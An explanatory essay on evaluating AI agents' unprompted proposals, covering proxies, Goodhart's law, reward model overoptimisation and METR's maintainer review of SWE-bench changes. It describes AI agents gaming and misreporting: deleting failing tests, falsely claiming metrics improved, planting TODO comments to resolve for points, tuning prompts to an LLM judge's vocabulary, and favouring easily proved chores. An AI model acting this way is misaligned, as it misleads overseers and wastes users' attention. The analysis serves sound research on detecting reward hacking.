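# Judging AI agents' proposals by usefulness, and how easily checked measures mislead

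## What it means to evaluate an AI agent's proposals

An AI agent is a program built on a large language model that can answer questions and also take actions, such as reading files, running code, browsing the web, and drafting and sending email. Most agents do tasks that people give them. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, anyone can evaluate its work by checking whether the bug is gone. By late 2026, several companies were also offering agents that look for work on their own. These are harder to evaluate because nobody wrote down what they should do.

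A *proposal* is an action that an agent suggests, drafts or starts without being told to do exactly that. An *action evaluation* is a procedure that scores proposals or actions in order to pick one, hold one back, report on the agent or train it. An evaluator can judge an assigned task by whether the agent did it, but has to judge a proposal by whether it was worth doing for this person at this moment, compared with whatever else the agent could have done and with leaving the person alone.

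### From assigned tasks to chosen ones

An everyday example is Claude Duet, an assistant from the AI company Anthropic. According to Business Today's *An AI assistant that works without being asked?*, it checks a user's connected accounts every few hours, flags what seems to need attention and prepares follow-ups. It waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. The user gives it access to the accounts and leaves it to find specific tasks, such as chasing an unpaid invoice. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example from a rival product, an assistant that notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

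The technical case is a code repository, the shared store of a software project's files and their history. Jules, Google's coding agent, scans repositories for TODO comments, which are notes programmers leave about work they have put off. According to Google's *Suggested Tasks*, when Jules finds one it can resolve, it shows a card with the suggested fix and the reasons for it, and the developer either starts the job or dismisses the card.

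A proposal in this sense must be more than an unprompted message. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) requires that the system itself introduce something the instruction does not entail, such as an opportunity, a moment or a subgoal, and that silence or some other action be a real option. A reminder that the user set for nine o'clock fails that test. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) makes a related distinction between autonomy, which is acting without supervision, and proactivity, which is deciding whether and when to act without a prompt, so an agent can be highly autonomous but hardly proactive.

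An AI agent can read the records it is given and still produce nothing from them. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four simulated public-service workplaces out of files, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning. The records contained problems that a careful reader could resolve, such as gaps in the data and reviews awaiting a decision. When told to write a short summary, ten models produced something in 86.0% of runs. Under open instructions such as "Do what you want.", they read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a file or a task of their own in only 18.7%. Pointing them to the material barely helped. When told to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing", nine of the models worked on one of the built-in problems in 3.1% of runs.

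These models were old and mostly small by the standards of late 2026. A newer one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on a built-in problem in 87% of its runs under that last instruction, so the low figures may not apply to current products. But a high task completion rate did not predict what the ten models would do when they had to find the work themselves.

### The path of one proposal

Bui and Evangelopoulos of Google Labs give a hypothetical example, without measurements, that is useful for following a proposal from start to finish. A payment provider announces that in two weeks it will retire an old version of its API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. An agent is watching the repository of a team whose checkout page uses that version.

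The agent receives the announcement as a release note, alongside code changes, tickets, chat messages and test results. Some systems filter these events as they arrive. The phone agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) drops low-value notifications and turns the rest into structured records with a source, a time, an urgency and a set of available actions. Evaluators can log what came in and when, and they need to, because it is fair to judge the agent only on what it could have known. If the filter wrongly drops an event, that event never leads to a proposal, and the scores for later stages will not reflect the missed event.

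The agent can form several candidates from the release note. It can notify the developer, ask whether the team plans to migrate, draft the migration, or stay silent, which also counts as an action. An evaluator can count and read these candidates if the system keeps even the ones it never showed.

Next comes a score. Bui and Evangelopoulos take their ideal rule from Eric Horvitz's work of 1999 on interfaces that share the initiative with their users:

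choose the action *a* with the largest E[*U*(*o*)] − *Cost*(*s*, *a*)

Here *o* is what the developer experiences as a result of the action, *U* is how useful that is to this particular developer, and E averages over the ways things might turn out. *Cost* is the harm done by breaking the developer's concentration in the current state *s*. Staying silent is the best choice when no other action has enough expected usefulness to outweigh that harm. Both terms are guesses when the agent decides. An evaluator can check the evidence straight away, by seeing whether the code really calls the old version and whether the release note really names it.

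On the first day, the agent should stay silent because no test fails and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. Later, the developer's branch touches the checkout code, a ticket in the current work plan depends on the same interface, the automated tests start to print warnings, and a chat thread confirms that the team plans to migrate that week. The agent should now notify the developer. The message could have had much the same wording on both days, so an evaluator who reads only the message cannot score the decision to send it. Human annotators can label the best action at each moment, using only what the agent could see then, and compare the agent's choices with those labels.

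The developer then accepts, edits, postpones, dismisses or ignores the message. This response often arrives within minutes and is the first data from the person the agent serves, but it is easy to misread. In *Blame My AI Agent*, Siegler (2026) describes giving three assistants access to his mailbox. He values their alerts but rejects every reply they draft because he is not ready to let an AI write in his name. A log of his clicks would wrongly suggest that he thought the drafts were bad.

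Then there is a wait. After some days the migration is finished and the tests pass. After two weeks the provider switches off the old version, and the checkout page works or it doesn't. Even then nobody knows whether the agent helped, because the team had already planned to migrate. The quantity that matters is *incremental value*: how much better things go for the user with the proposal than if the agent had stayed silent. Tang and colleagues write the net value of one policy π over a baseline π₀, which may be silence, as

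E[*Y*(π) − *Y*(π₀)] − λ · E[*C*(π) − *C*(π₀)]

where *Y* is the outcome, *C* collects the costs in burden, privacy and risk, and λ sets their weights. No single case supplies both halves of either difference, since the same two weeks cannot run twice. Estimating it takes many cases and some deliberate variation in when the agent intervenes.

Tang and colleagues tabulate thirteen representative datasets and studies, of which only two record any outcome for people. One observed 12 participants for about an hour. The other ran for a semester with 1,508 students but did not link students to their queries, so its data cannot be used to follow individuals over time. None of the thirteen can identify long-term incremental value. The selection is not a census of the field, but it fits a general problem, which is that measurements are plentiful in the first minutes after a proposal is made and scarce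 by the time its benefit appears.

### Four uses of a score

Evaluators therefore need a substitute measure of a proposal's benefit in the meantime. How badly a flawed measure misleads depends on how people use it, especially on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard some process searches for whatever scores high.

One use of evaluation is to choose among candidate proposals. Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that values and errors follow bell curves with the same spread. If the agent picks the best-scoring of ten candidates, the winner's score is on average about 2.2 standard deviations (of the true values) above the mean, and half of that lead is error. With a hundred candidates, the lead grows to about 3.5 standard deviations, and half is still error. The winner is still better on average than a random candidate, but by only half as much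 as its score suggests. The choice is also limited to the candidates the agent produced.

Deciding whether to show a proposal means comparing its score with a fixed threshold rather than with the scores of other candidates. If a scorer overrates every proposal by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more proposals pass the threshold and the user sees too many. A strict threshold applied to a long stream of candidates also favors proposals that were overrated by mistake, much as picking the best of a hundred does.

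A score in a performance report does not change the agent by itself. People may respond to it by rewriting prompts, swapping models or scheduling more runs to improve the score. They do this more slowly than an algorithm would, but they can change parts of the system that no algorithm has access to.

Training puts the most pressure on a measure because the score serves as a reward, and each update makes the agent more likely to produce whatever scored well, including proposals that scored well by mistake. Selecting among a hundred candidates can repeat the same scoring error a hundred times, but it doesn't make the agent any better at exploiting that error. Training reinforces the error and leads the agent to produce candidates it would never have come up with before. These uses also overlap. Developers dismiss a suggestion card from Jules to get rid of it, and Google uses the dismissals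 to improve later suggestions.

### Proof, activity and busywork

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the value somebody wants. Two kinds are common with agents. *Proof* is evidence that an evaluator can check easily, such as a passing test, a link, a log or a finished file. It can show that the agent did something, and often that it did it correctly, but not whether anyone needed it. Small jobs tend to produce proof sooner than large ones. An *activity measure* is a count of what an agent does or produces, such as tasks closed, changes submitted or tokens (the units of text a model processes) used. Kulkarni (2025), in *New updates make Jules a proactive AI partner*, reports that scheduled agents had made Jules one of the largest contributors to the repository of Stitch, a Google design tool. That may well reflect a great deal of useful work, but the ranking alone is not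 enough to tell.

Kozachek and Srivastava acknowledge this weakness in their own production rate, which does not distinguish an empty file from a report with wrong figures. They sorted the 305 open-ended runs that had written at least one file and found that 37% contained only boilerplate. Apertus-8B had the highest production rate, at 90.0%, but wrote only boilerplate in 52% of its open-ended runs.

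*Busywork* is work that an agent does, often correctly, but that is worth less to the user than the attention and resources it takes. The same output can therefore be busywork for one user and useful to another. A competent email draft is busywork for Siegler, who finds reviewing drafts tedious and rejects them all. The journalist in TechRadar's *'I closed my inbox and waited to see how the afternoon went'* got a drafted reply to a relative's message, added a little, and was glad to have it.

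A similar problem occurs within assigned tasks. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal and the agent spends resources on steps that look reasonable individually. One example is a checking agent that keeps rejecting answers because it accepts only those that are beyond doubt.

*Cheating*, unlike busywork, means passing the check dishonestly, for example by deleting a failing test or reporting that metrics improved when they did not. A false report can work because, as *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) points out, the judges built into agent platforms generally see only what the agent has put into the conversation, so they can assess the report but not verify it. A practical way to tell the two apart is to show the evaluator exactly how the agent obtained its proof.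 The agent cheated if this invalidates the proof, whereas the work was busywork if the proof is still valid but the user doesn't care about the result.

Tests that run every line of a module but verify almost nothing are a borderline case. They do raise test coverage, the share of code that the tests execute. An agent that reports only the coverage figure has done busywork, but if it reports that the module is properly tested, it has made a claim that people would reject if they knew how little the tests verify.

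*Incompetence* means that the work is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often found the problems built into Kozachek and Srivastava's workplaces, but in 35% of the same set of runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. It chose worthwhile work and sometimes did it wrong, which is roughly the opposite of busywork.

An alert in the TechRadar experiment is harder to judge. The journalist had asked ChatGPT for an alert about any email "that requires me to do something", and the first alert of the afternoon was about a bank's message that turned out to need no response. If looking over the message counts as doing something, the alert was correct but nearly worthless. Otherwise, the agent misread the email. The user loses the same minute either way, but the agent needs a better sense of what matters in the first case and needs to read more accurately in the second.

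*Routine maintenance* is dull but worth doing. Kulkarni mentions dependency checks (keeping the outside code that a project relies on up to date) and weekly housekeeping. This work can be mistaken for busywork because it is small, repetitive and easy to check, but it differs in what would happen if nobody did it. Resolving a TODO comment can be useful or busywork. The comment is slight evidence of value, because a programmer once thought the job worth writing down. But if the team will delete that module next month, resolving the comment is busywork, and neither the comment nor the passing tests will show that.

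*Reward hacking* means scoring high on a proxy while doing badly on the goal the proxy stands for. Cheating is the familiar form, but busywork also counts when the score rewards it. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of changes it submits can learn to submit a hundred trivial ones without deceiving anyone. Agents can also do busywork that nothing rewards. In a typical run in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment, the small model Llama-3.1-8B spent 36 of 50 turns listing directories, created four empty directories, and wrote the same kind of placeholder file three times.

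An AI agent's proposals can be evaluated on five qualities. High leverage means that a proposal's expected benefit is large relative to everything it requires and to the best available alternative. Grounding means that evidence independent of the agent's own account supports its claims about the world. Gating means that a proposal must meet certain conditions, such as having the user's permission, however well it scores elsewhere. Low noise means that the agent rarely takes up a user's attention without providing enough value to justify it. Usefulness to the user means that the user ends up better off than if the agent had stayed silent.

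## Why scoring on proof favours small, easily checked work

It can take weeks to find out whether a proposal left its user better off than no proposal would have, while a test passes or fails in seconds. Evaluators therefore tend, with good reason, to score proposals on proof.

### The case for proof

Scoring on proof is cheap because once somebody has written a test, running it again costs almost nothing. A common alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) estimates that one judgement by GPT-5.4 on a record of about 10,000 tokens costs roughly one US cent. At that price, judging a million attempts during training would cost about $10,000, and human experts would cost far more.

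Proof is also repeatable. A well-made test gives the same result every time it runs on the same code, so a developer can compare two versions of an agent without worrying that a reviewer's standards changed in between.

Proof also resists empty claims. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic change to a prompt raised an LLM judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. Belenky and colleagues report a related weakness in LLM judges, using a benchmark of cheating agents. At a threshold that wrongly accused 5% of honest runs, the judges caught 62% of the cheating runs when they could read the agent's explanations, but 44% when they saw only the commands and their results. Judges rely on the agent's own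 account, while a test's result does not depend on how the agent describes it.

A program can produce proof without a person, so developers can use proof as a reward in training. This method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, is common for mathematics and coding. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the method is still open to reward hacking, although people often assume that its objective checks make it safe. They reason that each check covers only a narrow part of what people want. For example, a checker that reads only the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess.

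All these advantages concern whether the agent did what it claims, not whether the work was worth choosing. An agent that chooses its own work can raise its score by choosing tasks whose completion is easy to prove.

### Thirty-two chores or one repair

Suppose an agent has eight hours to spend on either small chores or one large repair, with invented numbers for each. A chore takes 15 minutes and passes its check 98% of the time. If it passes, it saves the user 3 minutes, but reviewing it takes the user 3 minutes either way. The repair takes all eight hours and succeeds 60% of the time. If it succeeds, it saves the user 40 hours, and reviewing it takes one hour either way. There is a 50% chance overall that the repair succeeds and the agent confirms this before the score is due. The agent earns one point for each confirmed result.

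| | 32 chores | One repair |
|---|---|---|
| Expected points | 31.4 | 0.5 |
| Expected time saved | 94 minutes | 24 hours |
| Review time | 96 minutes | 1 hour |
| Expected net benefit | about −2 minutes | 23 hours |

An agent that maximises this score does only small, routine tasks. Its reports are true and nearly all its work is correct, but the user would have been slightly better off if it had done nothing.

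Better checking would barely help, because a confirmed success earns one point whether it saves three minutes or forty hours. If the agent could confirm every successful repair in time, the repair would earn 0.6 points instead of 0.5, and even a repair that was certain to succeed would earn only one. Scoring the success rate instead of the total would also ignore the time saved, so a 98% rate would beat a 50% rate.

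Scoring proposals by confirmed hours saved would reverse the ranking, because the repair would score 20 hours and the chores 1.6. The repair would fall behind only if its chance of confirmation dropped below about 4%, which could happen if the benefit took months to appear and the score was due every evening. But this score depends on an estimate of hours saved, which is harder to check than a test result.

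The repair's advantage in real benefit survives large changes to most of the assumptions. Its chance of success could drop to 2.4% before it did as badly as the chores. If a failed repair left damage, that damage would have to take up about 58 hours of the user's time on average to cancel the advantage. The chores would match the repair if each saved 47 minutes rather than 3. But if each saved even 10 minutes, a day of chores would be worth 3.6 hours, and the repair would need at least a 12% chance of success to beat them.

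The repair's value is also more easily lost. If the team plans to replace the faulty system next week, a successful repair saves only one hour, and the expected net benefit of the repair is minus 24 minutes. The chores would then be a better proposal than the repair, and proposing nothing would be better still.

The repair is also harder to learn from. Half of all repair days end with a score of zero, while fewer than 1 in 200 days of chores score below 29 points. A training process would need many repair days to distinguish a slightly better repair method from good luck, but it could detect an improvement at chores quickly.

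### The multitask model

Writers on management described this problem in people long before AI agents existed. Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* collected examples such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

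In the two-task version of the model, an employee puts effort *t*₁ into a task that the employer can measure and effort *t*₂ into one that the employer cannot. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured output. Measured output equals *t*₁ plus random error, so luck affects the employee's pay. The employee chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise pay minus both the personal cost of working, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and an allowance for risk.

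The result depends on how the two tasks interact in *C*. Suppose they compete, so that an extra hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. The employee works on the measured task until one more unit of effort costs α, and on the unmeasured task until one more unit would cost anything at all. The employee may still do some unmeasured work, because people like doing some work for its own sake. Raising α increases *t*₁, which makes effort on the unmeasured task more costly, so *t*₂ falls.

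A simple cost function shows the size of the effect:

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + ½*t*₁*t*₂ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂)

The last term is the employee's own enjoyment of the work. Solving for the best efforts at three levels of bonus gives:

| Bonus α | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value if both are worth 1 per unit | Value if unmeasured work is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
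| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A larger bonus makes the employee work more overall. If the two tasks are equally valuable, the employer gets more value with the bonus, even though the employee no longer does the unmeasured task. Under these assumptions about effort, the bonus reduces the total value of the work if a unit of the unmeasured task is worth more than twice a unit of the measured one.

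Holmström and Milgrom derive the employer's best bonus for the general case:

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the employer. *C*₁₂ is how strongly the tasks compete, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder as effort on it grows. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the employee is more averse to risk (*r*) or the measurement is noisier (σ²). When the displaced work is worth more than the extra work, the best bonus is zero or negative. Holmström and Milgrom also prove that if effort moves freely between the tasks and the employer gains nothing unless some of the unmeasured task is done, a flat wage is best, even for an employee who does not mind risk.

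Part of this also applies to a trained model. An agent with eight hours must take time from one job to do another, and reviewing one of its proposals leaves the user less time for the others. If only one kind of work affects the reward, training makes the agent do more of it.

The employee in the model also dislikes effort and risk, wants money, can turn the job down and understands the pay scheme in advance, and these assumptions do not carry over to a language model. A language model's weights change only when someone trains it, so a deployed agent does not drift towards a score that nobody uses to train, select or instruct it. The advice to pay a flat wage also has no close equivalent, because it relies on people doing some unmeasured work out of interest. A language model has only the habits that earlier training left in it, and further training on a narrow reward can remove them. However,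 a developer can start a second copy of the agent to do the repair, which relieves the shortage of agent time but not of the user's attention.

Practice on checkable work may also give a model skills that it uses on large repairs. In that case, *C*₁₂ is negative, and a stronger incentive on the measured task improves the unmeasured one. This is an argument for training on proof, but better repair skills do not help the user if the agent has learned to choose chores instead.

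A later result does not assume wages or a dislike of effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), as summarised in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), studied rewards that cover only some of the features that matter. They assumed that each additional unit of a feature is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the others. Under suitable conditions of this kind, optimising the incomplete reward can make the true value arbitrarily low.

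### When a score is hackable

Skalse and colleagues also give a formal definition of when a proxy can mislead. A *policy* π is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and *J*(π) is the total reward that the agent can expect from following it. Write *J*₁ for the true reward and *J*₂ for the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

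*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

Switching from a policy of "always attempt the repair" to "always do chores" raises the score from 0.5 to 31.4 points but lowers the real value from 23 hours to minus 2 minutes.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how a small change can make a safe count hackable. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, and the robot's score is the number of rooms it cleans. The score never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot can score higher by cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen, even though those two rooms together are worth only 2.5. A plain count is safe in this house as long as no room is worth more than the other two combined, and it would also be safe for proposals of about equal size.

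Their main theorem covers sets of policies rich enough to let the agent adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction. On such a set, if two rewards are unhackable and neither rates all policies the same, they must rank every policy identically. The reason is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of that list. Unless the two sets of weights point the same way, some small change in behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that already score well are considered, because the agent can still adjust those in any direction.

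The conclusion changes for a finite list of policies, such as a fixed menu of approved routines. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward, some different, non-trivial proxy is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction that the policies' lists of action frequencies must not all lie on a single straight line. The theorem guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists, but the one a developer has actually written may still be hackable.

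The definition is very strict. It treats trivial and disastrous disagreements between score and value alike, and it includes policies that no realistic search would find. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable pair is far from certain to be hacked in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that an imperfect score is safe, but it does not predict what a particular agent will do.

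*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard too restrictive and proposes another, which Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) adopt in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with true reward on what a reference policy does, such as the agent's behaviour before training. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference. This definition fits practice better, since developers usually test a score on the proposals their agent makes today. But the correlation may not hold for other kinds of proposal. If the agent has only done chores, "passed its check" predicts value perfectly, because a passing chore saves three minutes and a failing one saves nothing, but developers can't infer from this how the same score will rank a repair.

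### Four ways that score and value come apart

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) divide it into four mechanisms that often occur together but call for different remedies.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from error in the score, as in the earlier calculation for picking the best of a hundred candidates. That calculation assumed that value and error vary equally, which gives a correlation of about 0.7 between score and value. A proxy for a proposal's worth may have a much lower correlation with its value. Suppose the correlation is 0.3 and that score and value are jointly normal (together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). An evaluator who could see value directly would choose a proposal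 about 2.5 standard deviations above average. Choosing by score would yield a proposal only about 0.75 standard deviations above average in value (0.3 × 2.5).

Those 0.75 standard deviations are still a gain, but the result depends on the bell curves. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors are normal. If very large errors are more common than very large values, score and value can be negatively correlated among the top scorers, so that the highest-scoring candidates are worse than those just below them. Liu and colleagues derive a worst case using only the correlation and how much selection changes what gets chosen. For a correlation of 0.3 and a choice among a hundred proposals, their formula allows the chosen proposal's average value to be about 5.5 standard deviations below the mean. Disastrous proposals would have to be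 concentrated among the very highest scores, which would be strange, but a correlation measured across all proposals cannot rule it out.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to correct, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the scores are can use Bayes' rule to pull them towards the average. But with proposals, this correction favours small work if the evaluator uses one average for every kind of work. Estimates for large repairs are noisier than estimates for chores, so the correction pulls them harder, and a repair with a high estimate loses much of its lead.

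*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship with value no longer holds. Among human programmers who each finish a handful of tasks a week, those who finish more may well contribute more, and reviewing their work takes too little time to notice. An agent that finishes 32 chores a day takes up 96 minutes of its user's time in reviews. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data and warns that a change in the relationship is harder to foresee than noise. An evaluator can limit how far the agent moves from familiar behaviour and recheck how well the score tracks value as it moves.

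*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone acts on a feature that accompanied value but didn't produce it. Suppose that proposals with detailed written plans usually succeed, because people write such plans for work they already understand. If a developer rewards plans, the agent will attach one to every proposal, but it may not understand the work. Collecting more past proposals would not reveal the mistake, because plans did predict success in the old data. The developer would have to require plans for a random half of proposals and compare the results.

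*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent that responds to the score. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with the possibly legendary story of colonial officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A coding agent that earns a point for each resolved TODO comment could leave TODO comments in its own code and resolve them the next day. It could do this without planning to deceive anyone, because training will reinforce leaving the comments if doing so happens to be followed by more points. To prevent this, the evaluator must keep the agent from creating the evidence that earns its points.

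None of the four mechanisms requires a faulty check. In the case of the chores and the repair, the checks are nearly perfect, but they don't measure the size of the benefit. If the evaluator believes that each passing check is worth about the same, this case is closest to the extremal kind. That belief does little harm while all the candidates are chores, but it does a great deal of harm once the agent can choose a repair.

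### What happens as selection gets stronger

A score that works under light selection can fail under heavy selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements, made at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 series. The researchers studied reward models, which are language models trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring human preferences at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those pairs to train smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

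The imitation's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of *n* answers, the gold score closely followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would typically write. (Formally, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β the rate at which overoptimisation eats into it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. If ten candidates gave the best result, for example, about 740 would bring the gold score back to where it started. For reinforcement learning the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

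Larger reward models were more robust, and more training data generally helped, but a larger answering model overoptimised by about the same amount as a small one. Penalising movement away from the original model worked much like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. They also showed that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the decline, because it only makes the true gain smaller than the measured gain. They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which the reward models were scoring answers unlike any they had trained on.

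These numbers are now mainly of historical interest because the gold standard was itself a model, the answering models were too weak to manipulate their evaluator deliberately, and every prompt was an assigned task. But *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rises and then falls as various reward models choose among more answers.

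Stronger selection by score does not always lower the true reward, though. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analyse methods that generate several candidates and choose among them by score. Under their assumptions, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection grows stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

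Wahi gives the example of a generator with five possible outputs. The most valuable is worth 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. Another is worth only 0.1 and appears once in 200 draws, but a flaw in the proxy gives it the top score. A single random output is worth 0.31 on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight outputs raises the average to 0.68, because eight draws usually include a good output and rarely include the overrated one. With a hundred draws the average drops to 0.29, below that of a random output, and with thousands it approaches 0.1. When Wahi makes the most common output the overrated one instead, the average falls as soon as there is more than one draw.

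The same could happen to an agent that drafts proposals and shows the one that scores best. A rare kind of overrated proposal may never appear while the developer is testing with eight drafts, but may win regularly once the agent produces a hundred. Where the peak falls depends on both the generator and the score, so developers have to measure it on the evaluation they actually use.

### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

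Wang and colleagues offer a more general account, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It explains reward hacking through three processes.

*Objective compression* means reducing everything people care about to a score that contains much less information, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. In the earlier example, a three-minute saving and a forty-hour saving both count as a "confirmed result", and optimising for points alone cannot distinguish them.

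*Optimisation amplification* is the pressure to find high scores, which tends to lead an agent to the easiest way of earning them. If a chore and a repair earn the same point and the chore takes 1/32 of the time, the agent moves towards chores. The more serious forms of reward hacking in the survey, such as manipulating a judge or rewriting tests, can result from the same pressure if they are even easier.

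*Co-adaptation* means that the evaluator and the agent change in response to each other. Wang and colleagues argue that the two often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

The hypothesis is useful for organising known cases, but it is not a tested law. Wang and colleagues overstate it when they call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising through a narrow score. Wahi points out that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur. A single number is enough for a decision if it ranks the options correctly. For example, if a score overrates every proposal by the same amount, the highest-scoring proposal is still the best. Wahi also distinguishes co-adaptation, in which repairing the evaluator can start a new round of adaptation, from the simpler case in which the agent keeps adapting to an evaluator that never changes.

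Once an agent has learned to propose chores, its team sees mostly chores and writes more and better checks for them, so chores become even easier for the next version of the agent to prove. If the team later trains an LLM judge on the proposals that users accepted, nearly all the examples will be small. The judge could then become very good at telling good chores from bad ones, despite having seen almost no examples of worthwhile repairs.

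## Work that passes its checks and is still not wanted

The figures for the chores and the repair were invented. Most of the real evidence on how far a passing check can differ from a person's judgement comes from programming. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code, send back or reject. Researchers can therefore run the tests on a change and also ask a maintainer whether they would merge it.

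### Maintainers compared with tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that companies long used to compare coding agents. Each comes from a real issue (a bug report or request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects, and a human programmer has already resolved it. The agent is given the issue and the code from before the fix. An automated grader then runs hidden tests, some to check that the issue is resolved and others to check that the rest of the program still works.

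METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to three of these projects. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The changes covered 95 of the 500 problems and came from five models, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to ignore their usual rule that a change must include its own tests, which favoured the agents.

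Maintainers make mistakes and differ in taste, so a rejection does not prove that a change was bad. To measure how often maintainers reject acceptable changes, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly the following averages:

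| | Five AI models | Human programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automated grader | 58% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 23% | 68% |
| Accepted, after adjustment | 33% | 100% |

The maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written ones. METR concludes that, even allowing for rater error, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass.

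Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI work as often as good human work, and that they never accept bad work. If they sometimes accept bad work, the real gap is larger. The baseline also comes from only 47 changes, and METR's margins of error leave out this uncertainty. From sampling error alone, the baseline could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The baseline would have to be as low as 39% for the gap to disappear.

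The gap also varied by project: 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's.

Some rejected changes did not fix the problem, or fixed it and broke something else. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing changes that had not really solved the problem. Claude 4 Opus failed clearly fewer tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional passing changes were poorly written.

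METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length.

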